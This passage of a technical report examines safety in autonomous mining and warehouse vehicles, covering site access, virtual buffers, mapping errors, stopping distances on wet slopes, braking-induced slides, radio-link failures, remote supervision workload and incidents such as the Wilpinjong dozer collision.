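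Where vehicles do share roads, the mine controls who enters. The Department of Mines and Petroleum advises mines to plan where entry and exit points go and how to control them, protect the perimeter and put up signs. Typically, the driver stops at the entrance, checks that the vehicle's site-awareness equipment is working and calls the control room. A supervisor confirms that the vehicle appears on the control system's map before letting it in. The driver reports again on leaving so the control room knows who is still inside.

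The site-awareness system sends the manned vehicle's position to the control system, which can keep driverless trucks away. It also shows the driver the trucks' positions and permission lines on a screen. In a typical system, software draws a virtual buffer around each equipped vehicle. The buffer moves with the vehicle, and a driverless truck slows down or stops if its route would take it into the buffer.

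The buffer has to be larger than the vehicle because the reported position is always slightly inaccurate and slightly out of date. A light vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers about 11 metres per second. If its position is accurate to within two metres and its last report is one second old, it could be 13 metres from where the map shows it. If the report is three seconds old, it could be 35 metres away. A bigger buffer allows for longer delays but also makes trucks stop for vehicles on neighbouring roads that are not in their way.

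The buffer protects only vehicles that carry the equipment. A delivery lorry or a contractor's van usually doesn't, so an equipped vehicle has to escort it. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends written rules covering the escort vehicle, its driver and communication with other traffic. Vehicles that visit regularly, such as those delivering freight, can have fixed routes.

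An escort does not fully protect the lorry following it, because the control system tracks only the escort vehicle. If the lorry falls behind at an intersection, a driverless truck may get permission to cross between them because the system's map shows a clear road. The mine can enlarge the escort's buffer, require the two vehicles to stay close together, or stop the trucks along the route. Stopping the trucks reduces production the most but depends least on the lorry driver keeping up.

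Emergency crews need similar help. The 2015 code calls for procedures to isolate all or part of the autonomous area and shut down the machines. A member of the autonomous mining team should brief the emergency crew and may have to escort them to the scene.

### Locking a work area

Some jobs need a space that no driverless machine can enter. Before repairing a section of road, the crew asks the control room to lock it, which prevents the control system from sending trucks through. The crew should then check that the locked area on the map matches where they will work, put up a physical barrier, and confirm that the trucks have left. The control room should reopen the road only after everyone has reported leaving.

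The Department of Mines and Petroleum calls for marking off the area both physically and virtually when people maintain autonomous equipment. Physical markers such as signs are needed to stop human drivers, and a locked area in the computer system is needed to stop driverless trucks, which follow that system rather than road signs. The department also recommends procedures for checking and clearing an area, and for acknowledging the change, when a site switches the area between autonomous and other modes.

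The 2026 traffic code has a stricter rule for working areas where several machines operate and the site cannot separate vehicles by size. According to the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety, all mobile machines in these areas, manned or driverless, must stop before support vehicles or pedestrians enter. People on foot cannot make eye contact with a driver to check that a driverless machine will stay still, so they depend on the control room's confirmation.

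The code therefore recommends that people speaking over the radio identify vehicles by call sign or number, not by a person's name, and acknowledge each message before acting on it. "Truck 14 has stopped" is much safer than "he's stopped" when a crew is about to walk onto a road.

### When the map and the ground disagree

A 2014 collision between a driverless truck and a manned water cart shows what can happen when a road exists only in the software. According to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, driverless trucks were hauling mine waste on night shift in an open pit. A control room operator directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to get into position under an excavator's bucket.

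Staff had released the loop for use in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told other drivers what it was for. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, did not know the truck would turn across the road and tried to avoid it when they realised. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not respond in time. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the cart driver.

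Signs would have warned the driver that trucks might turn there, and a pre-shift briefing could have done the same. Without either, the mine relied only on the driver noticing a new line on the cart's site-awareness display while driving a heavy vehicle at night. The display allowed the driver to monitor the truck's path, but WorkSafe Western Australia found that the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

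The following year, the Department of Mines and Petroleum listed the failure to turn a virtual intersection into an actual one among the risks for mines to consider. The 2026 code requires mines to have a process for managing traffic changes, which must include assessing the risks and telling people about the changes. Under the code, an intersection on a main haul road should have Give Way or Stop signs no more than 10 metres from the through road, and raised traffic islands to slow turning vehicles.

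A loop beside an excavator may not get that treatment. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety notes that mines frequently form and remove temporary haul roads, usually to lower design standards than permanent ones. It is easy to add one of these roads to a digital map but forget to inspect it or put up signs. One solution is to keep each new road locked in the control system until someone has inspected it and confirmed that the signs are in place.

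In the May 2018 incident with the autonomous drill, the cones on the ground were in the right place, but the boundary in the control system was wrong. The drill did not respond to the cones, and it stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill only after workers had alerted the control room. The 2026 code recommends hard barriers such as windrows over cones for closing off roads and work areas. A windrow is harder to overlook and may slow a machine down, but it won't necessarily stop one. In June 2014, a haul truck mounted a windrow after its check driver apparently switched it to manual by accident.

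The workers could raise the alarm in 2018 because drills move slowly. A haul truck at 40 km/h covers 15 metres in less than 1.5 seconds, which is too little time for a radio call and a reply. A mine that makes the same mapping error with trucks can't count on bystanders to correct it. Someone, preferably not the person who drew the new boundary, needs to compare it with the markings before the machine moves.

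Changes to a site can make both mine exclusion zones and warehouse floors less safe. When miners break through from a new tunnel into a loader area, they create an entrance with no barrier, and until the mine installs one, a person could walk in without stopping the loaders. In a warehouse, a truck may be set to mute its person detection at a particular conveyor. If staff move the conveyor without updating the truck's map, the truck will still mute detection in the old place, which may now be a walkway. A row of pallets left along a wall can also reduce the clearance below 500 mm, so that an aisle no longer meets the conditions for the truck's normal speed.

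### Misread screens and misplaced trust

People can also misunderstand a correct map, as the water-cart driver did in the June 2019 near miss. The light tower shining towards the windscreen would have made it harder to check the display against the view outside.

To use a mapping display, a driver has to find their own vehicle on the screen, pick out the truck that matters, judge which way it is heading and match all this to the road ahead. A mistake may not be the driver's fault alone, because the mine chose the screen and positioned the lights. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety advises mines to make sure that lighting does not blind or distract nearby drivers.

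Simpler warnings may help. North American Mining recommends clear alerts that fit the situation, such as spoken instructions and simple graphics. A driver who hears "stop, truck from the left" doesn't have to interpret a map. However, people can learn to ignore warnings if there are too many, as control room staff at Northparkes found with fault alarms.

Drivers may also trust a driverless truck too much, even when they know exactly where it is. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list over-trust among the new ways automated mining can fail, along with unauthorised access and data entry mistakes. The danger grows with good experience, because a driver who has seen driverless trucks stop for other vehicles hundreds of times may pull out in front of one and expect it to stop again.

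That expectation can be wrong even when the truck's equipment is working. In the 2014 collision, the truck detected the water cart but was too close and moving too fast to avoid it. Detection can also fail. WorkSafe Western Australia (2025) reports that driverless trucks did not detect a person who was about to board.

A driver may end up in front of a driverless truck after misreading a display or trusting the truck too much, and the two errors can look the same from outside. Investigators can recover the truck's path from its data, but they have to ask the driver what he or she expected it to do. The two errors need different remedies. A better display helps a driver who doesn't know where the truck is, but does little for one who expects it to give way. That driver needs a firm rule to keep clear of driverless trucks, and training that includes cases where a truck failed to stop.

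Automating the water carts would have removed the drivers from both the 2014 and 2019 encounters. As mines automate more such vehicles, a growing share of the people who enter the zone will have irregular jobs, such as repair crews and visiting contractors. They will have less practice at reading the displays than the water-cart drivers had, so mines will need to rely more on escorts and locked work areas to protect them.

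## What makes a driverless vehicle stop, and when does stopping fail?

Permission lines, buffers and locked work areas protect people only if the trucks can stop in time. Any one of several separate conditions is enough to stop a driverless haul truck. The table shows a typical arrangement for a surface mine, though suppliers differ in the details.

| Cause of the stop | What triggers it | Role of the radio |
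|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The truck's radar or lidar picks up something in its path | None |
| Manned vehicle nearby | The virtual buffer around an equipped vehicle overlaps the truck's lane | Carries the vehicle's position |
| Lane breach | The truck's measured position moves outside its lane | None |
| End of the permission line | The control system has not granted the next section | Carries the permission, so the truck stops without it |
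| Lost radio link | Messages from the control system stop arriving | Its absence is the trigger |
| Emergency stop | A person sends a stop command or presses a button on the machine | Carries a command sent from a distance |
| Internal fault | The truck's own checks find a problem, such as a failed sensor or low brake pressure | None |

A single fault can affect several of these triggers. Permissions, vehicle positions and stop commands often share one radio network. An error in the truck's estimated position can make both the lane check and the buffer check unreliable. All seven triggers rely on the same brakes and tyres.

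Driverless trucks brake much harder in some stops than in others. A truck nearing the end of its permission line can slow gently, because the end point is already on its route. The Western Australian incident summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce mention "medium" braking, "critical" braking and an exception mode in which the truck applies all its brakes. In January 2015, a truck went into exception mode as it turned towards a light vehicle at an intersection. The light vehicle's driver braked too, and the two vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

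A mine can also run a machine without some of these stop triggers. In May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales reversed into an excavator with its operator in the cab. No collision avoidance system was operating. The dozer kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several times. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, because it had lost traction and its control system had registered a fault. The excavator's operator was not injured.

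### How reliable must a stop be?

Detecting a person and braking is a safety function, which means that its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the control equipment that performs such functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour.

| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
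|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

The warehouse truck standard, ISO 3691-4, sets minimum performance levels for particular functions. TÜV Rheinland counts 27 functions in the 2020 edition. Parking brake control needs only level b, while person detection and the main brakes need level d.

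Even level d allows some failures in a large fleet. Suppose a warehouse company runs 50 trucks for 6,000 hours each per year, a total of 300,000 hours. If the brake control only just meets level d, the company should expect a dangerous failure about once every three years. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a person would also have to be in the truck's path at the time.

The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 sets no performance level for steering but requires the brakes to act if steering fails. *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the American National Standards Institute's guide to the current edition, says the brakes should come on automatically when the truck loses power or loses control of its speed or steering. The truck should also stop if it exceeds its rated speed. This makes sense for a slow truck on a level floor, where stopping is usually the safest response to a fault.

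A performance level covers only the control equipment. A truck can detect a person and brake without any fault, yet still hit them because the floor is wet. The standard therefore separately requires that the truck be able to stop within the range of its person detection. According to ANSI, the manufacturer specifies the conditions for this, such as speed, friction, gradient and load.

The older European standard, EN 1525, required a truck's person-detection system only to produce a signal that would let the brakes stop the truck. TÜV Rheinland points out that the newer rule requires an assessor to examine the whole system, including the brakes. A good test result still applies only to the conditions the manufacturer specified, which may not include an oil spill.

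### Stopping distance on a slope

The same rule makes sense for a mine, but conditions there vary much more. Suppose a truck is travelling at speed *v* down a slope at angle *θ* to the horizontal when an obstacle comes within range.

Before the truck begins to slow, the sensors must confirm the obstacle, the software must issue a command, and the brakes must build up force. If these steps take a total time *τ*, a truck moving at speed *v* travels a distance *vτ* during the delay.

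Two forces then matter. Gravity pulls the truck down the slope with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, where *m* is the truck's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The tyres can hold it back with a force of at most *μmg* cos *θ*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. Subtracting the first force from the second and dividing by the mass gives the greatest possible deceleration:

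*a* = *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*)

A vehicle that slows steadily from speed *v* covers *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Adding the distance travelled during the delay gives the total stopping distance:

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*))

The next table applies the formula to a truck travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) with a one-second delay. The friction values, 0.5 for a dry road and 0.25 for a wet one, are illustrative.

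| Road | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, dry | 11 m | 13 m | 24 m |
| 10% descent, dry | 11 m | 16 m | 27 m |
| Level, wet | 11 m | 25 m | 36 m |
| 10% descent, wet | 11 m | 42 m | 53 m |

The descent adds only 3 metres to the stopping distance in the dry but 17 metres in the wet. Gravity cancels about a fifth of the tyres' grip on the dry slope and two-fifths on the wet one. If the friction coefficient drops to 0.15, the total stopping distance rises to about 138 metres. At 0.1, the grip only just balances the pull of gravity, so the truck cannot stop before the slope ends, however early it detects the obstacle.

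A 10% descent is realistic. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes a manned haul truck that went out of control in August 2018 on a 1,250-metre ramp with a grade of 8% to 10%. The truck crashed into a windrow and the driver died. The mine limited loaded trucks to 20 km/h on the ramp. At that speed, the formula gives a stopping distance of 16 metres on the wet descent, less than a third of the distance at 40 km/h.

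A mine can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If a truck reliably detects a person at 30 metres, it can travel at about 47 km/h on the dry level road and still stop in time. On the wet descent, the limit is about 29 km/h. Current trucks cannot recognise a wet road by themselves, so people have to set the lower limit.

The real stopping distance may be longer than the formula gives, because the truck's mass cancels out only if the brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip, and a fully loaded truck's brakes may not be. Brakes also malfunction or lose pressure, and SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents*, which covers mine vehicles in general, draws attention to how often this happens. It also lists steep gradients and poor road surfaces as common contributors to incidents.

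Sensors may also fail to detect an obstacle until it is well inside their normal range. In March 2016, the driver of a water cart in Western Australia saw a driverless truck approaching on the cart's screen and judged that there was room to turn. The truck braked when its sensors detected the cart, but its wheels locked and the two collided. According to the regulator's summary, the truck's view was impaired because the truck was approaching from the cart's offside. A longer rated range would not have helped if the sensors could not detect the cart from that angle.

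### When braking makes a slide worse

The stopping-distance formula also assumes that the truck keeps pointing down the road. On a slippery surface, hard braking can prevent this, because the tyres need the same grip for braking and for steering. In a simple model, the combined force cannot exceed the available grip:

√(*B*² + *S*²) ≤ *μN*

Here *B* is the braking force, *S* is the sideways force that steers the truck, and *N* is the force pressing the tyre onto the road. If braking takes 90% of the available grip, about 44% remains for steering. If the wheels lock, the truck slides and steering has little effect.

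In February 2016, a driverless truck lost traction near an excavator on a road that a water truck had recently wetted. It braked, slid out of its lane, corrected its path and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. Then part of it crossed the lane boundary again, which triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid for about 20 metres and came to rest about 4 metres outside its lane.

This truck first lost traction before it braked. It recovered, but slid again when it braked heavily for the second breach.

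In July 2017, an empty truck was travelling at 47 km/h down a curved 7-degree ramp (a grade of about 12%) when its rear wheels lost traction. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h while staying in its lane. It then left its programmed path, which triggered critical braking, and slid sideways into a windrow. An initial investigation found signs that the ramp had been overwatered.

The timings suggest that critical braking achieved little. The truck lost 38 km/h in the roughly five seconds before critical braking began, an average deceleration of about 2.1 m/s². It took another four seconds to lose the last 9 km/h, an average of only 0.6 m/s². This is consistent with the wheels having locked or the truck sliding sideways. The comparison is rough because the published figures are rounded and the truck ended up against a bank.

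According to the regulator's summary, data from the truck showed that it had operated as designed, so the problem is with the design rule. Braking hard after a lane breach makes sense if the truck is following a wrong path on a good surface, but if it left the lane because it was sliding, hard braking can use up the grip it needs to get back.

The truck that rolled over in May 2018 turned sideways and slid from a wet part of the ramp onto a dry part. A truck moving sideways on a slippery surface tends to keep sliding, but if its tyres suddenly grip, they slow the bottom of the truck while the top keeps moving. On level ground, it can tip over if the coefficient of friction *μ* is greater than *w*/(2*h*), where *w* is the distance between the left and right wheels and *h* is the height of the truck's centre of gravity. The grip that normally helps a truck stop therefore probably helped overturn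 this one. The published summary does not mention braking, so this accident shows the danger of sliding, but not necessarily of stopping.

It is also unclear whether braking caused the March 2019 collision between two autonomous trucks at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. *BHP blames heavy rains autonomous trucks crash* puts the accident at about 11 pm on 16 March and implies that both trucks lost traction. But Andrew Chaplyn, the regulator's director of mines safety, told the trade outlet ATN that an unloaded truck lost traction during the storm and slid into the path of a loaded one. The trucks were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h when they collided, and nobody was injured.

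The storm arrived so suddenly that BHP had not yet lowered the trucks' speeds. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* says the state's 2015 code had no specific advice on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending operations in adverse weather. AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports that the regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls at the site while it investigated. Stopping the trucks in a storm is sensible, but on an already slippery ramp they need to slow gently.

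A study of Jimblebar's records from 2014 to 2018, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, gives better evidence that stopping can itself cause a slide. Several trucks slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting objects on the road. The detection system could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a centre divider or a vehicle without site-awareness equipment, so a truck could brake hard and lose control because of a plant it could have driven over safely.

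Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce these false alarms but could also make a truck miss a person. Lower speeds on wet roads help with both problems because the truck has more room to stop and can brake less sharply. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found that the most common hazard for automated trucks was road conditions, including objects on the road, while for manned trucks it was the driver's awareness.

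Hard braking can be dangerous indoors too, because it may make a forklift tip or drop its load. ANSI requires the load to stay within set limits during an emergency stop, and says trucks should monitor their speed to remain stable.

### What happens when the radio link fails

Most systems stop a truck that loses contact with the control system, because a supervisor can no longer send it a stop command. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a case where a trailer providing wireless coverage failed and two trucks stopped, as the protocol required. When one piece of network equipment serves a large area, its failure can stop many trucks at once, wherever they are.

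Designers have to choose how soon a truck should stop after it loses its network connection. At Jimblebar, losing the connection stopped trucks immediately and often made them leave their lanes. Hitachi's trucks can first finish the section of road they have been granted, which may avoid a sudden stop on a wet bend.

Continuing is also risky. At 40 km/h, a truck travels about 111 metres in ten seconds. No other driverless truck should enter the granted section during that time, but a person might, and a supervisor who noticed could not stop the truck by radio. Whether it is safer to stop or continue depends on how reliable the truck's own sensors are, how long the section is and how slippery the road is.

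The link's return can also be dangerous. In February 2019, a driverless truck reversed into a parked one at Fortescue Metals Group's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia. The news report *Not so autonomous* says it was moving at low speed and nobody was injured. A fuller press account, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, gives the following sequence:

1. The truck was reversing when it lost its wi-fi connection, and it stopped.
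2. The connection returned. The truck's lidar detected the parked truck behind it, and the truck stayed where it was.
3. The truck then reversed into the parked truck.

Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision was not caused by any failure of the company's autonomous haulage system, and that its driverless trucks had safely travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012. Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree. They say some kind of error clearly occurred in communication between the truck and the control room, and that the consequences could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck.

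If the press account is right, the truck at first responded correctly to both the lost link and the obstacle, but nothing kept it stationary afterward. The public accounts don't explain whether the software restarted the truck, a person sent a command, or the lidar stopped detecting the parked truck. Gaines's denial is hard to accept without more detail, because the haulage system includes the network and the rules for restarting, and that system let a truck reverse into an obstacle it had already detected. She may have meant that no component broke.

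Haight and Burgess-Limerick also heard from mines that object detection does not work well in reverse, and that trucks had hit undetected obstacles behind them. A system that performs well on the haul road may therefore perform much worse at a loading area, where trucks often have to back into position.

Even less is known about why a driverless Caterpillar truck at the Centinela copper mine went over a drop after losing its communication link on 12 November 2026. Diario El Zonda puts the accident at about 7:15 am and reports no injuries. *Camión autónomo se desbarranca en Minera Centinela tras perder comunicación durante operación* (Bejarano, 2026) reports that the company isolated the area and began gathering evidence. Sernageomin, the Chilean mining regulator, confirmed the accident, but the first reports include no findings from the regulator about the cause.

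Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal*, based on a report by the mining news site Redimin, suggests that the truck left its path because the remote operator could not steer it or apply its emergency brakes without a signal. This doesn't fit how driverless haul trucks normally work, since they steer themselves and should stop without a command when the link fails.

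Several other explanations are possible. The truck may have braked when it lost the link and slid over the edge. An electrical fault may have cut the radio and disabled part of the steering or brakes. Or the truck may have left the road for an unrelated reason, such as a mapping error or a collapsing edge. To tell these apart, investigators would need the truck's record of speed, steering and brake commands, the exact time it lost the link, and marks on the road.

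### When standing still is not safe

Engineers define a safe state as a condition in which a hazardous event is unlikely. For most industrial vehicles this means stopping, but a stopped truck can still be in danger or create it.

A truck that stops on a ramp blocks part of the road. In October 2018, other driverless trucks at a Western Australian mine had to pass a stopped truck in a single lane. If the ramp is wet, a following truck may be unable to stop behind it. In February 2020, after rain, one driverless truck ran into the back of another on a pit ramp, although it is unclear from the published summary whether the truck in front had stopped.

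Whether stopping is safe also depends on where the truck is. A truck that stops beside a weak pit wall or a crumbling edge may be safer if it moves a little further. According to Diario Huarpe, on slopes and near pit edges, momentum can carry a heavy truck off the road before it stops.

A better design would therefore choose how to stop the truck based on the reason for stopping and the truck's location. A truck that detects a person ahead has to brake at once. A truck that has only lost its radio link could slow gently and stop on the next level stretch within its granted section, if its positioning, steering and brakes are working. A truck with a brake fault may not be able to wait for level ground, and steering it into a windrow at low speed may be better than letting it gather speed downhill.

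A truck that has stopped in exception mode can start again by itself once the cause clears, for example when a light vehicle's buffer no longer overlaps its lane. While stopped, it may look the same from outside as a truck that someone has shut down.

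## What can a remote supervisor see and do?

When a driverless truck stops and cannot resume on its own, a supervisor in a control room has to find out why. The control room may be beside the pit or hundreds of kilometres away. The supervisor works from a map of the fleet, a list of alarms and sometimes images from the machines' cameras.

A remote supervisor misses much of what a driver would notice. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that operators taken off the machines can no longer use sight, hearing, touch and smell to spot a developing fault, which makes it harder to detect. A driver might smell hot brakes or feel the wheels slip, but a supervisor learns of either only if a sensor measures it and the software reports it.

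### The supervisor's tasks

Supervision combines several tasks that allow very different amounts of time. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Task | Example | Time usually available | What the supervisor depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Sending trucks to a different excavator | Minutes | An up-to-date plan for the shift |
| Setting speed limits and closures | Lowering the limit on a wet ramp, or locking a road for a repair crew | Minutes, if someone gives warning | Reports from people in the pit |
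| Answering alarms | Finding out why a truck has stopped | Minutes if the truck is standing still, seconds if it is moving | Alarms that separate urgent faults from trivial ones |
| Stopping machines | Halting one truck or the whole fleet | Seconds | Noticing the danger, and a working radio link |
| Driving remotely | Filling a loader's bucket, or making a dozer's first pass | None to spare, because the machine needs constant attention | Clear camera views and little delay |

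A remote supervisor is well placed to assign work and close roads, because both can be done well before a truck arrives. Emergency stops do not suit remote supervision because they leave so little time to react. Remote driving also takes the supervisor away from other tasks, since a person steering one machine cannot watch the others.

### How far a truck travels before a person can stop it

To stop a truck, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out which truck is involved and what it is about to do, and then send the command. Suppose these steps take two, three and two seconds, and it takes one more second for the command to arrive and the brakes to build up force. The total delay is then eight seconds.

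The table compares this with the one-second delay assumed earlier for a truck's own sensors. The truck is travelling at 40 km/h in the same road conditions as in the earlier stopping-distance table. In the last row, the supervisor is busy with another truck for the first 30 seconds.

| Who or what triggers the stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Total, level dry road | Total, wet 10% descent |
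|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truck's own sensors | 1 s | 11 m | 24 m | 53 m |
| A supervisor watching the right screen | 8 s | 89 m | 101 m | 131 m |
| A supervisor busy with another truck | 38 s | 422 m | 435 m | 464 m |

To stop the truck in time on a good road, even an attentive supervisor has to see the danger about 100 metres ahead. For the supervisor to be able to stop it within 30 metres there, the truck could travel no faster than about 13 km/h. A pedestrian without a radio tag may not appear on the supervisor's map.

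Real reaction times will vary with the display and the person. A site can measure its own by simulating a hazard during a normal shift, without warning the supervisor, and timing the response. A test that the supervisor expects would underestimate reaction times, because it would not show the lapses of attention that also affect safety drivers.

Stop commands are still useful against dangers that develop slowly, such as an unequipped van entering the far side of the pit. But they cannot be the last safeguard for a person in the path of a fast truck. The truck has to detect the person and brake by itself, or the site has to keep the two apart.

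### The Wilpinjong collision

The Wilpinjong collision described earlier happened while the supervisor was busy with another machine. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous dozers from a trailer on 27 May 2019, with an experienced operator giving instruction.

Each dozer worked in its own slot, a strip of ground in an area about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide. It pushed rock forwards, reversed to the back of the slot and started again. Behind the slots, a manned excavator was clearing loose material at the highwall, the steep rock face left by mining.

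The trainee's main screen showed four camera views from whichever dozer the trainee selected. A small side panel showed two views from each of the others. Cameras that could have shown the whole area had not been reset, and their pictures had to share a screen with another system.

The excavator did not appear on the trainee's map. It had equipment for only one of the mine's two positioning systems, and a damaged sensor had disabled it. The dozers' collision avoidance equipment could not protect a machine whose position was missing from the system. The boundaries in both systems did not help either, because the excavator was inside them throughout the shift.

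The remaining safeguards were a windrow, a procedure and the radio. The windrow, a bank of earth, was meant to mark the back of the slots, and manned machines were not supposed to enter a slot where a dozer was working. After a meal break, the excavator's operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer, but they did not go over where each dozer was. The operator thought all three dozers had moved to the southern end. One was still working further north, in slot 16, and heaps of excavated material blocked his view of it.

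He resumed work at 1.30 pm, moving south between the highwall and the windrow. About ten minutes later he passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16, facing away from the dozer. The trainee had been watching a second dozer. When the third stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it and was trying to find the fault. The second and third dozers were about 50 metres from slot 16.

The first dozer finished its push and reversed into the excavator, shoving the 120-tonne machine about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall. The excavator's operator called on the radio as the dozer kept hitting his machine, but other calls blocked the channel. By the time he had changed channels and reached the trainee, the dozer's software had stopped it. The stop came about 14 seconds after the first contact, after the dozer's tracks had slipped for five seconds.

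According to the NSW Resources Regulator's preliminary account, *Dozer and excavator collision* (2019), the excavator's operator had no other way to stop the dozer. The collision also damaged the excavator's ladder, so he needed help to get down.

The trainee was understandably looking elsewhere, because one dozer had stopped and needed help while the dozer in slot 16 seemed to be working normally. Fault alarms tend to draw a supervisor's attention to machines that have already stopped, which are often the least dangerous at that moment. The experienced operator in the trailer did not prevent the collision either, so a second supervisor may add little if both are dealing with the same fault.

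The mine had also increased its fleet of semi-autonomous dozers from one in 2015 to three in 2017 and four in 2018, although the fourth was under repair on the day of the collision. The NSW Resources Regulator reports that the mine did not consider in its risk assessment whether more dozers, moving more often, needed more controls. The mine had identified collision avoidance for manned machines as an option in that assessment but decided that it was not reasonably practicable. In a preliminary assessment, the regulator found no material breach of safety law.

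After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that tracks its position. Supervisors and operators get an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator, and at 20 metres the dozer stops automatically. A dozer also stops if the excavator enters the dozer's active slot. At 5 km/h, for example, a dozer covers the five metres between the two boundaries in less than four seconds, so the alert alone would rarely give a supervisor time to act.

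Everyone entering the area must now carry a device that stops all semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. This matters because the person in danger is often the first to notice it. With such a device, the excavator's operator could have stopped the dozer without finding a free radio channel.

Two features of the new arrangement need care. A supervisor can override a proximity stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer, which could travel about 42 metres in that time at 5 km/h. The mine has also stopped using windrows inside the area and now relies mainly on the electronic systems. A broken sensor had helped hide the excavator, and the regulator's account does not explain whether the dozers stop if the new equipment fails. However, the mine requires staff to check that the systems are active before work begins.

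### Speed limits on wet roads

A supervisor who sets a speed limit in time can prevent an emergency that no stop command could deal with. The study of Jimblebar's records found that the driverless trucks could not detect wet roads and relied on people to impose lower speed limits.

In a manned fleet, a driver who feels a truck slipping can slow down and warn the others. Driverless trucks of this kind keep to the speed they have been given, so if the supervisor reacts late, every truck using the ramp may be travelling too fast. But the supervisor can slow them all with one command, whereas some drivers in a manned fleet might ignore a warning.

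Even a short delay can matter. Suppose 20 trucks each drive up and down a ramp once every 30 minutes. If it takes ten minutes for someone to notice rain, call the control room and get the speed limit changed, trucks will make about 13 trips up or down the wet ramp at the dry-road speed. At Jimblebar in March 2019, a storm arrived before staff had lowered the limits, and two trucks collided.

Water carts also make roads wet, but this is easier to plan for. A control system that tracks the carts could lower the speed limit behind them until someone confirms the road is dry enough. It could do the same during storms using rain gauges, although a gauge at one end of a large pit may stay dry while rain falls at the other. Trucks could also report wheel slip, but only after at least one has started to slip.

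The Department of Mines and Petroleum's advice to stop work in bad weather also depends on someone deciding to stop while the trucks still appear to be running well. A mine can make that decision easier by agreeing in advance how much rain triggers a lower limit or a halt, so the supervisor does not have to weigh safety against production each time.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

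The published figures for mines are mostly numbers of machines per person, not measures of workload. One worker estimated about 25 haul trucks per person, and the figures are up to four dozers at the Queensland mine and three loaders at Northparkes.

These numbers differ largely because the machines need different amounts of help. A loader usually needs a person for every bucketful. At Wilpinjong, the supervisor remotely drove the first push in every new slot. After 12 passes without intervention, the dozer could not continue until the supervisor reconnected to it. A haul truck may complete many trips without needing anyone.

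One supervisor cannot closely watch 25 trucks. Dividing each hour equally would give each truck 2.4 minutes and leave no time for other work. In practice, the trucks run unwatched and the supervisor responds when one needs attention.

A simple model shows how the workload grows. Let *n* be the number of trucks, *λ* the number of times per hour that each running truck needs help, and *s* the average time in hours that the supervisor spends on each call. If trucks rarely have to wait, the supervisor is busy for roughly this share of the time:

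*ρ* = *nλs*

Suppose each truck needs help once every two hours and each call takes three minutes. With 25 trucks, *ρ*, the estimated share of a supervisor's time spent on calls, is 25 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 63%. With 35 trucks it is about 88%. The true shares are somewhat lower, at 59% and 80%, because a truck waiting for help makes no further calls.

The waiting time grows much faster than the fleet. If calls come at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 3.6 minutes with 25 trucks and 8.3 minutes with 35, so 40% more trucks more than doubles the wait. The input values are invented, but a mine could replace them with figures from its own control-system records.

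Calls can also come in clusters, such as when a network fault stops many machines together. *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*, an Agri-Pulse article on farm machinery in California, reports objections to remote supervision, including that eight tractors might stop at once or that the operator might need a bathroom break. If one supervisor spent three minutes on each machine, the last of the eight would wait 21 minutes. That may be harmless in an empty field but not on a wet haul ramp, where other trucks could run into the stopped machine. The bathroom break is a serious objection too, because a site that relies on one supervisor needs someone to take over.

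Alarms can overload a supervisor even when no truck needs help. If each of 25 trucks raises four alarms an hour, one arrives every 36 seconds on average. Northparkes found that useless alarms can hide a critical one. Removing them is probably safer than asking supervisors to concentrate harder.

To decide how many vehicles one person can supervise, a site would need to know how long stopped machines wait, how many alarms need action, how often several machines need help at the same time, and how quickly supervisors notice a simulated hazard. It should measure these on bad days as well as normal ones, because a supervisor who can handle a given number of vehicles on a dry afternoon may not be able to handle as many when a storm brings speed changes, slipping trucks and radio calls all at once.

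### What European law requires

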